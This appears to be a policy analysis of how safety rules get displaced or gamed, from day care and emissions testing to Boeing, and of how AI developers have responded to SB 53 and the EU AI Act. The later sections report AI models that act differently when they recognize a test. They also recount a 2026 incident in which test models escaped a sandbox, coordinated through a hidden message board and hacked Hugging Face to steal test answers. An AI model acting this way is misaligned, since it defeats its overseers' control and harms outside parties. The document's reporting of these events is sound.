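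Currie and Hotz compared deaths among children under 5 with deaths among children aged 5 to 9, whom day-care rules should affect much less. In states with the education rule, the younger group had relatively fewer deaths from accidents not involving cars. But more of them died as pedestrians hit by cars, which canceled about 41 percent of the gain. They attribute this increase to children being displaced from day care, because a small child is more likely to be near traffic while accompanying someone on errands than in a day-care center. Deaths from cancer and deaths of car passengers, which the rule shouldn't affect much, didn't change significantly.

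On net, the rule reduced deaths from the two kinds of accident combined by about 3.6 percent. On the study's assumption that a fifth of these deaths happen in child care, that is about 18 percent of the deaths in care. The floor therefore lowered total risk, even though it probably put some children in more danger.

In the survey, the odds that a child aged 1 to 3 attended a center, rather than being cared for only by their own family, were 39 percent lower under the education rule. Given how many children used each kind of care, this implies, as a rough estimate, that centers lost more than a third of their places. The estimate mostly compares states, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop.

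Whether that is too many depends on how dangerous the alternatives were. Suppose the rule made centers 30 percent safer. Currie and Hotz cite Atlanta research that found 14.3 injuries needing medical attention per 100 children a year in day care, compared with 35 in the wider community. At those rates, the break-even share is 17 percent, and the rule would have backfired. But in the survey, 2.8 percent of children in centers had an accident in a given quarter, compared with 3.1 percent of other children, which puts the break-even share at 74 percent. The fall in deaths fits the survey's figures better. Children in centers may also come from more careful families, in which case the alternatives were even less dangerous than they looked.

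The study's headline estimate that the education rule cut reported accidents by 72 percent is hard to believe. Only 9 percent of children aged 1 to 3 were in centers in a typical quarter, and 27 percent were in other care not provided by their own family. Even preventing every accident in care would not reduce the total by nearly that much. Trained caregivers might also have taught parents and children to avoid accidents, but the effect on deaths is a more plausible guide to the rule's benefits.

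Other day-care rules had similar drawbacks to the education rule but no clear benefit. Requiring insurance reduced the use of centers by about as much as the education rule did, and requiring more than one inspection a year reduced the use of care among black children. Neither rule consistently reduced accidents, and both were associated with relatively more accidental deaths among the younger children, although the result for insurance is only weakly significant. Currie and Hotz think these rules may have done more harm than good, but they also suspect that states with frequent inspections differed in other ways. The published version of *Accidents will happen?* (2004) likewise finds that stricter education requirements reduced injuries and pushed some children into riskier care.

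### Do-it-yourself repairs

Customers can also leave a regulated market by doing the work themselves. Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston tested for this in 1981, using signs of poor work in seven licensed occupations, such as accidental deaths by electric shock for electricians. *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (Svorny, 1997) reports that they found fewer licensed workers where licensing was stricter, and signs of worse service where there were fewer of them. They concluded that licensing lowered the quality people received.

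The explanation is plausible, because a homeowner who can't afford an electrician may try to fix the wiring alone. But the study compares places instead of following them as their laws changed. A place with few electricians may have more shock deaths because its buildings are older or more people work around farm equipment. The death counts also don't distinguish a homeowner's mistake from an electrician's, so we can't tell from them how many customers switched to doing their own repairs. Without both that number and the relative danger of home repairs, nobody can compare the displacement with a break-even share.

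Svorny warns that false correlations are a problem throughout this literature and notes that results vary by occupation. Carroll and Gaston, for example, found better lawyers in states with stricter licensing. Their work on electricians is useful mainly as a reminder that people who stop buying a safer service may still need the job done.

### Borrowers who left the banks

When banking rules became stricter after the 2008 financial crisis, American home buyers could borrow instead from shadow banks, which are lenders that don't take deposits and face lighter regulation. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of this growth came from regulation.

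Four increases in the burden on banks, including higher capital requirements and more lawsuits over mortgages, each affected some parts of the country more than others. Banks lent less where the burden grew most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In one study's model of the mortgage market, regulation accounted for roughly 60 percent of shadow banks' growth and better technology for roughly 30 percent. The figures in the study's 2017 draft were up to 55 percent for regulation and 35 percent for technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*.

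The 60 percent is a share of shadow banks' growth, not the share of bank lending that moved. For example, if shadow banks' market share had risen from 25 to 50 percent, regulation would explain 15 of those 25 percentage points, or a fifth of the banks' original 75 percent share.

Moving a fifth of the lending would nearly cancel the benefit in the earlier example with a break-even share of 23 percent. But that example assumed uncovered work was twice as hazardous as covered work had been before the law, and the mortgage study didn't measure whether shadow banks' loans were more dangerous to the financial system. If they were no riskier than bank loans had been before the new rules, the benefit would disappear only if all the lending moved. Buchak and colleagues find that online lenders, the fastest-growing group of shadow banks, seemed to offer a better product and charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage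 points more for it. These lenders also depended heavily on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the mortgage market, so part of the risk may have moved to public institutions.

### Production that moves across a border

When a rule makes production more expensive in one state, plants in a neighboring state can produce more, so production can move even if no factory does. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) models this for industries such as electricity, where a few firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. In the model, covered firms pay for their pollution, exempt firms don't, and each firm's pollution per unit of output stays fixed.

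When covered firms produce less, the price rises and exempt firms expand. If demand is a straight line, each exempt firm adds as much output as the whole market loses on balance. With one exempt firm, a cut of 2 units by covered firms leads it to add 1 unit, and total output falls by 1. With *n* exempt firms, they replace *n*/(*n* + 1) of the covered firms' cut. If pollution per unit is the same within each group, this gives

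offset = *n*/(*n* + 1) × (exempt firms' pollution per unit / covered firms' pollution per unit).

If exempt firms are as dirty as the covered firms, one exempt firm cancels half of the covered firms' reduction in pollution, and four cancel 80 percent. Total pollution rises if a single exempt firm is more than twice as dirty as the covered firms, or if four are more than 1.25 times as dirty.

An exemption can also help by moving production to a cleaner firm. If a rule covers one of two firms and the exempt firm is less than half as dirty as the covered one, total pollution falls further than it would if the rule covered both.

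Fowlie then simulated a limit on greenhouse gases from California's electricity supply. A rule covering every supplier cut emissions by 9 to 10 percent, but one that exempted out-of-state plants cut them by only about 3 percent. Extra emissions from the exempt plants canceled 62 to 65 percent of the covered plants' reductions. The partial rule still reduced total emissions, but each ton cut cost almost three times as much as under the full rule in the 2007 draft, and more than twice as much in the version Fowlie published in 2009.

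These short-run results are for a pollution charge and don't carry over directly to a safety floor. A floor can make covered firms cleaner, which the model assumes can't happen. If the cost of complying doesn't vary with output, a floor also gives covered firms no reason to produce less, unless it makes them close.

*Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) compared plants in California with plants elsewhere, before and after the state introduced a cap-and-trade program, which limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits. Firms that had trouble raising money moved output and emissions to underused plants they owned in other states. Their emissions rose more in those states than they fell in California, so their total emissions increased. Firms with easier access to money didn't move production this way, but they didn't reduce their total emissions either.

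*Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system shifted emissions out of Europe from 2007 to 2014, even to countries with lax climate policies. The study used emissions reports from 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them covered by the system. These companies already had sites in several regions, so they should have found it easy to move production.

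The result doesn't show that a stricter system would have been equally harmless. Permits were cheap for much of the period, and many manufacturers received some of them free, so moving would have saved little. The companies also reported their own emissions, and those willing to do so may have been unusually committed to reducing them. Still, the study is good evidence that firms don't relocate just because they can, since moving has its own costs and may not be worthwhile to avoid a modest rule.

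### Firms that stay below the threshold

Rules that apply only above a threshold can displace activity even if no one changes supplier or location. Many French labor rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Before a 2017 reform, for example, these firms had to have a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above.

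The burden of the rules, estimated from the distribution of firm sizes, was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The rules kept productive firms too small, and wages didn't fall to compensate, which together cost about 3.4 percent of national income. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3 percent.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just below 50 employees were also less likely to innovate. When demand for their products grew, they responded with less innovation than other firms, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold. The rules reduced innovation across France by an estimated 5 to 6 percent, mostly by preventing small improvements rather than major inventions.

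Neither study measured accidents or the share of dangerous work that escaped the rules. But if a firm stays at 49 employees and changes nothing else, its work is no more hazardous than it would have been without the law. The break-even share is then 100 percent, and if a tenth of the activity stays below the threshold, the law loses a tenth of its benefit. The law would increase overall risk only if staying small or splitting up made the work more dangerous, for example because two firms of 30 people can't afford the safety engineer that one firm of 60 would have hired.

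Some firms may also report 49 employees when they have more, and so avoid the law without reducing their activity. But a job that a firm doesn't create isn't necessarily displaced risk. If a larger competitor that follows the rules does the work instead, the threshold may lower risk while wasting money.

### What made displacement large

The measured offsets range from nothing to more than the whole gain.

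| Case | Gain canceled elsewhere | How activity could move |
|---|---|---|
| Education rule for day care | About 41% | Parents could turn to informal care |
| California electricity (simulation) | 62–65% | Out-of-state plants sold the same product |
| California cap and trade, firms short of money | Over 100% | Firms had spare plants in other states |
| EU emissions trading, multinationals | None detected | Firms had foreign sites but little to gain by moving |

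How easily buyers can find a substitute explains much of the difference. Buyers can't tell which plant produced their electricity, so they switch to an exempt supplier without noticing. By contrast, Svorny points out that a patient who wants an unlicensed surgeon might have to travel to another country. Customers also have more reason to look for a substitute when a rule raises prices sharply. Insurance requirements for day care drove children away without making those who remained noticeably safer.

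Substitutes don't matter much if production is hard to move. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, model the American cement industry, where imports had reached more than 20 percent of the market. Cement is heavy, and Fowlie and colleagues distinguish markets open to imports from landlocked ones sheltered from foreign competition. The same rule can therefore displace a lot of production near a port and very little inland. In California, the firms that moved emissions already had underused plants elsewhere, so they didn't have to build new ones.

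How much harm is done when activity moves depends on how hazardous it is in the place it moves to. In Fowlie's two-firm model, an exempt firm that is a fifth as dirty as the covered one cancels 10 percent of the gain, while one that is three times as dirty cancels 150 percent. Researchers usually know much less about this hazard than about how many customers or how much output moved. In the day-care figures, for example, two reasonable estimates of the danger outside centers gave break-even shares as far apart as 17 and 74 percent.

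Displacement is easier when a rule depends on where a firm makes a product. If a rule covers only electricity generated in California, the state's power plants lose business to plants in other states. Efficiency standards for washing machines apply to every machine sold in the United States, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by moving its factory. Fowlie and colleagues find that charging domestic cement producers the full cost of their emissions lowers total welfare, partly because of imports, while policies designed to limit the shift of emissions abroad can raise welfare.

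Rules based on sales have gaps too. An electricity company can sell its existing clean power to California and its dirty power to everyone else, which changes the emissions counted in California but not the total. These rules work best when the harm comes from using the product. If the harm comes from making it, a seller can still do the dangerous work elsewhere for customers the rules don't cover.

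## Passing the test without becoming safer

A firm that is still subject to a rule can reduce the rule's benefit by doing little more than it literally requires. This risk is greatest when a regulator can test only part of what makes a product safe.

### Effort goes where the regulator looks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how rewarding one part of a job can make the whole job worse. For example, if teachers were paid according to their students' test scores, they would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to measure. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks. If nobody can measure one essential task, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even when it can measure the other tasks perfectly.

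Holmstrom and Milgrom write about employers, but regulators face a similar problem. Suppose a developer's safety staff split 100 hours evenly between a standard test for dangerous knowledge and an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has listed. Let the value of each activity be the square root of the hours spent on it, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The total value is √50 + √50, or about 14.1. A law then requires a version of the standard test that takes 90 hours. With the same staff hours, the total falls to √90 + √10, or about 12.6, even though the value of the standard test, which the regulator sees, rises by a third. The developer would have to add about 12 hours of staff time to restore the original total.

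The two activities may also help each other, since software written for the required test might make unexpected problems easier to find. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that stronger rewards for measured work make sense in such cases. A regulator can't copy the flat wage, because dropping the test would mean dropping the floor. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A law could similarly require a separate team for the open-ended search.

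### When the regulator's measurements are noisy

Ronnen's model assumes that every firm obeys the floor. Chen and Serfes (2011), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, take the same two-firm market but let the regulator see each firm's quality with random error. A firm pays a fine proportional to how far its measured quality falls below the standard. Improving quality by one unit therefore saves it

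fine per unit of shortfall × probability of measuring below the standard.

The weaker firm usually finds it cheaper to improve a little and pay some fines than to comply fully. In the paper's numerical example, it chooses a quality of 0.048 without a floor, and a standard of 0.22 raises that only to about 0.050. The fine in the example is very small, so the pattern matters more than the exact figure. Raising the standard further, to 0.23, improves the better firm more than the weaker one. The weaker firm is so far below the standard that it will almost certainly fail either way, while the better firm is close enough for a small improvement to change its chances of passing. Raising the fine by 5 percent instead improves the weaker firm several times as much as the stricter standard does.

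According to research that Chen and Serfes cite, a third of California's nursing homes still broke the state's minimum staffing rule three years after it took effect, and the homes already near the standard improved most. An AI law with small fines and an imprecise test could likewise put more pressure on a fairly careful developer than on a careless one.

More accurate inspection doesn't always improve safety, either. A firm that complies may keep a margin above the standard in case the test underrates its safety, and it can reduce that margin once the test becomes more precise.

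A floor can help buyers even when it doesn't stop firms from cheating. In one numerical example from Panzar and Savage, costs vary so much that 44 percent of firms with a good reputation cheat on it. With a floor halfway between the lowest and highest quality, no fewer firms cheat, but their products can't be as bad. The average quality that buyers get from firms with a good reputation rises from 0.56 to 0.78, and the price rises by only 2 percent. This benefit depends on the model's assumption that the government enforces the floor perfectly.

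### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Chen and Serfes cite vehicle emissions as something regulators can measure accurately. Volkswagen was already defeating those measurements when they wrote. According to the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, the diesel Jetta could be sold in the United States only if it emitted no more than 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States had software that recognized the official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

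Outside researchers found the first evidence that Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator, CARB, credits researchers at West Virginia University working with a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. Their measurements led the EPA and CARB to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. It had installed the software used to cheat in 11 million cars worldwide, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019). In 2011, the European Commission's own research center had reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions.

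Much of the harm fell on people who had never bought the cars. *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2019) used the spread across the United States of cars rigged to pass emissions tests as a natural experiment. Where these cars raised car exhaust by 10 percent, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9 percent and acute asthma attacks among children by 8 percent.

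The EPA began screening cars for such software within a week of accusing Volkswagen. The company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, together about $7,300 per American car. As of early 2019, no EU country had fined a carmaker under the vehicle-approval rules, although some had used other laws.

The EU added an emissions test on public roads. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed it by emitting no more than 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. The two earlier generations had averaged about 450 and 800 milligrams per kilometer on the road. But the European Court of Auditors warns that carmakers may design for the test, which doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C.

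### Europe's fuel figures

Carmakers could improve their official fuel figures without any illegal software. An EU rule announced in 2007 and phased in from 2012 to 2015 limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars. These emissions depend directly on fuel use. Carmakers paid the facilities that ran the laboratory test, and the rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test cars. Companies taped over seams, removed side mirrors and overinflated tires.

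*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared official fuel-use figures with 24 million fuel purchases by Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than in the test, and those released in 2014 used almost 55 percent more. About 65 percent of the improvement in test results since the policy began did not appear on the road. The gap grew for all ten brands compared, and it still grew after accounting for distance driven, car model and the age of the car. Every carmaker faced the policy, so the study has no unregulated group for comparison and relies mainly on timing to argue that the policy caused the gap.

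False gains on this scale would make a safety floor much more fragile. If 65 percent of the safety improvement were false, the break-even share in the earlier example would drop from 23 percent to below 10 percent.

Buyers had little reason to object. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a rule requiring a 5 percent cut in average emissions, which carmakers met entirely by manipulating the test. Buyers gained about €215 per household compared with honest compliance. Lower prices, which resulted from companies avoiding the cost of complying, were worth €232, while choosing cars on false information cost buyers only €17. The harm fell on outsiders, because the emissions cut disappeared and people bought more cars, expecting to spend less on fuel. Buyers lost only in a version where honest compliance was so cheap that its fuel savings outweighed its cost. The published article, Reynaert and Sallee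 (2021), keeps the conclusion that buyers usually gain. AI customers may be no more eager to expose a developer whose shortcuts make its product cheaper and endanger mainly other people.

In the simulations, cheating also put pressure on honest firms. With the rule in place, a company that cheated alone raised its profit by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent without it. A company that stayed honest while all the others cheated lost 16 percent with the rule, compared with 10 percent without it. A floor that is easy to game can therefore hurt the firms that comply with it.

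The German press reported researchers' findings on the gap in 2013. The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new models to carry devices that record actual fuel use. But it also planned to set future targets as percentage cuts from results under the new test, which gave carmakers a reason to overstate their initial emissions. The European Court of Auditors reports that among 114 vehicles approved under the new test, declared emissions were on average 4.5 percent higher than measured emissions. In response, the Commission decided to use the measured values.

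### Boeing's delegated certification

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft design, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets safety standards. Congress allows the FAA to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. On the 737 MAX, employees paid by Boeing reviewed the company's work on the FAA's behalf.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Certification relied heavily on written safety assessments, including assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a malfunction. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development but didn't send the FAA any certification documents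 detailing the change. Key FAA engineers said they hadn't known about the change.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the software seem unimportant, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on training. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who did work delegated by the FAA perceived undue pressure. The FAA's own staff also missed or accepted serious weaknesses, so delegation was only part of the problem.

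These failures came to light only through the crashes and the investigations that followed. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, forbids companies from interfering with them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

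### What failures can't tell us

Scandals can show how a safety floor fails, but not how often. Investigators studied Volkswagen and Boeing because something had gone wrong, and certifications that work rarely get the same scrutiny, so relying on scandals could overstate the failure rate. It could also understate it, because undetected cheating never becomes a case. The fuel study is less affected because it covers much of the car market, but the researchers also chose a market where people already suspected manipulation.

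Aviation as a whole has a much better safety record than the 737 MAX. Large American passenger airlines carried billions of people between February 2009 and January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one passenger. Drug approval has had successes too. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

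These records show that strict approval rules can coexist with high safety, but not that the rules caused all of it. Airlines also learned from decades of public accident investigations and improved their training. Drug and airline regulators can measure something fairly close to the outcome that matters, which AI regulators cannot yet do. Clinical trials measure what a drug does to patients, and airlines make enough flights to reveal many faults before they cause a disaster.

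### When passing still means something

Unannounced checks make it harder to behave well only for the test. Volkswagen's software worked because it could recognize the laboratory test's fixed pattern. The EU's new methods for finding such software include surprise testing. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test. An inspector could mix test requests with ordinary customers' requests, so that neither the company nor the model could easily tell them apart.

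Measurements from real use can reveal what a test leaves out, as data on Dutch fuel purchases did. AI regulators could sample actual use and count how often safeguards fail, although catastrophes are too rare to measure this way.

Testers also need independence from the company they test. Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once plants stopped choosing and paying them, and the researchers who exposed Volkswagen didn't depend on its business. But independence doesn't help much without access and money. The EU now lets outside groups test cars and makes manufacturers share the necessary data, but the European Court of Auditors expects the high cost to limit how much testing these groups do. Outside researchers can buy access to a released AI model, but they can't test one that a developer uses only internally unless the developer grants access or the law requires it.

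Finally, cheating has to cost more than it saves. For a company that cares only about money, this means

probability of getting caught × penalty > savings from cheating.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a developer has a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught, that penalty deters it only from skipping work that costs less than $100,000. At the same odds, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter it from skipping a $50 million testing program, unless the developer also feared lawsuits or losing customers.

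## How AI developers have responded to rules so far

Safety laws for frontier AI developers are recent. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that for the first year the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, could only engage with companies informally. There is a fair amount of evidence about what companies published in this period, less about what they did internally, and almost none about harm.

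### Frameworks and model reports

At least one of the less careful companies started to publish more. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and released its Grok 4 model that July without a safety report. It published both documents in August 2025, the month the EU duties began. The law may have prompted this, but researchers at rival companies had also publicly criticized xAI.

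The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, grades the leading developers, and its 2025 grades showed little improvement among the weakest. Between the July and December editions, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and xAI and Meta stayed at around D. The December edition came out after the EU duties had begun and California had enacted SB 53, but before SB 53 applied. A safety floor that worked as intended would narrow the gap between careful and careless firms, but by December the gap had, if anything, widened slightly.

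The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores how much developers disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to about 41 in December 2025. Part of the drop is due to harder questions that the researchers introduced in between, but the scores provide no evidence that the EU duties made companies more open in the first months the duties applied. In July 2026, when SB 53 was also in force, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute had warned that many frontier developers were "quietly walking back safety commitments".

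TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, which had the best grade in both editions, had dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. The company argued that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. But it also promised regular public risk reports. SB 53 may have given Anthropic a reason to drop an ambitious promise, but its stated reason was competition, and in the race models, developers make the same retreat without any law.

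In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). No law specified where OpenAI had to set the threshold, but SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore a threshold in its own framework once a model reaches it. The pause came weeks after OpenAI's models had hacked another company, so embarrassment may have influenced the decision more than the law did.

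### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The company's framework calls for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

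OpenAI denied this. It said the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

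California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty seems to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the evidence and judged whether the model passed. A regulator could challenge any of these steps, but it would have to argue about what the company's own wording means.

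### A serious incident that the state laws missed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

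Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. At a hearing in August, an official from the office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. Those incidents did not trigger the law's reporting requirement either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

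*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) attributes the gap to the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack arguably involved such deception outside a test of this kind, but increased catastrophic risk is very hard to show for an incident that did little damage. A developer would often have to investigate to find out whether all the conditions hold, although reporting is meant to give officials the facts they need to start an investigation.

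SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which might have revealed warning signs. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The duty covers only assessments that the company has made, so it reveals little about dangers the company hasn't examined. At the August hearing, the legislator who chairs the state's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

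Investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident, but OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity. The company had noticed irregular behavior in May, well before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, so their report contains much more about the models' behavior than about the company's.

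### How the rules changed after the incident

The incident changed the regulation OpenAI asked for. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) had urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later it wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary and might also create a "moat" against smaller competitors. A request for regulation isn't evidence of safer conduct, though OpenAI says it has already adopted expensive controls of this kind.

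California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation of the hack. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more information from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. In September Gov. Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend rules on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists two other new California laws, one creating a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and one requiring AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would also slow AI advances with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce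 bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence for later rules, and adds that the state still has to build independent assessment and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this defense, since legislators now know which gaps to close. But they learned about the gaps from voluntary disclosures, which a less forthcoming company wouldn't have made.

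### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta, which refused to sign, isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way.

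xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supports AI safety. Its objections were to the rest of the code, particularly the copyright rules. The refusals therefore don't line up neatly with attitudes to safety, since a company can reject the code because of its copyright chapter or sign it mainly to reduce paperwork.

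Signing also didn't guarantee cooperation. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but hadn't yet discussed access to Anthropic's models. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by IAPP, said the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to provide access.

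Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grades, was slower than a competitor to open its model to this regulator, and it agreed less than two months before the regulator could have required access. The company may have had security reasons for limiting access to a dangerous model. But the timing fits the pattern in older industries, where firms responded to the enforcement they expected.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

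The AI Office gained its formal powers on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Borak (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions about their heavier duties. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other firms' models.

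The EU learned more than California did in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. The briefings came days before the EU's enforcement powers began, which may have encouraged the companies to be forthcoming.

The Commission has moved slowly since then. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree about what the Act covers, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The coverage is unclear because the Act mostly regulates models placed on the European market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

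*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission had not announced any fines. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several advocacy groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Even the procedure for fines was unfinished in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to act, with extensions up to ten. A fine that may take years to arrive is a weak deterrent in an industry where companies replace their best models every few months.

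### Hiring algorithms in New York City

The best measurements of compliance with an AI law come from New York City's Local Law 144, a bias-audit rule for employers rather than a safety floor for AI developers. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

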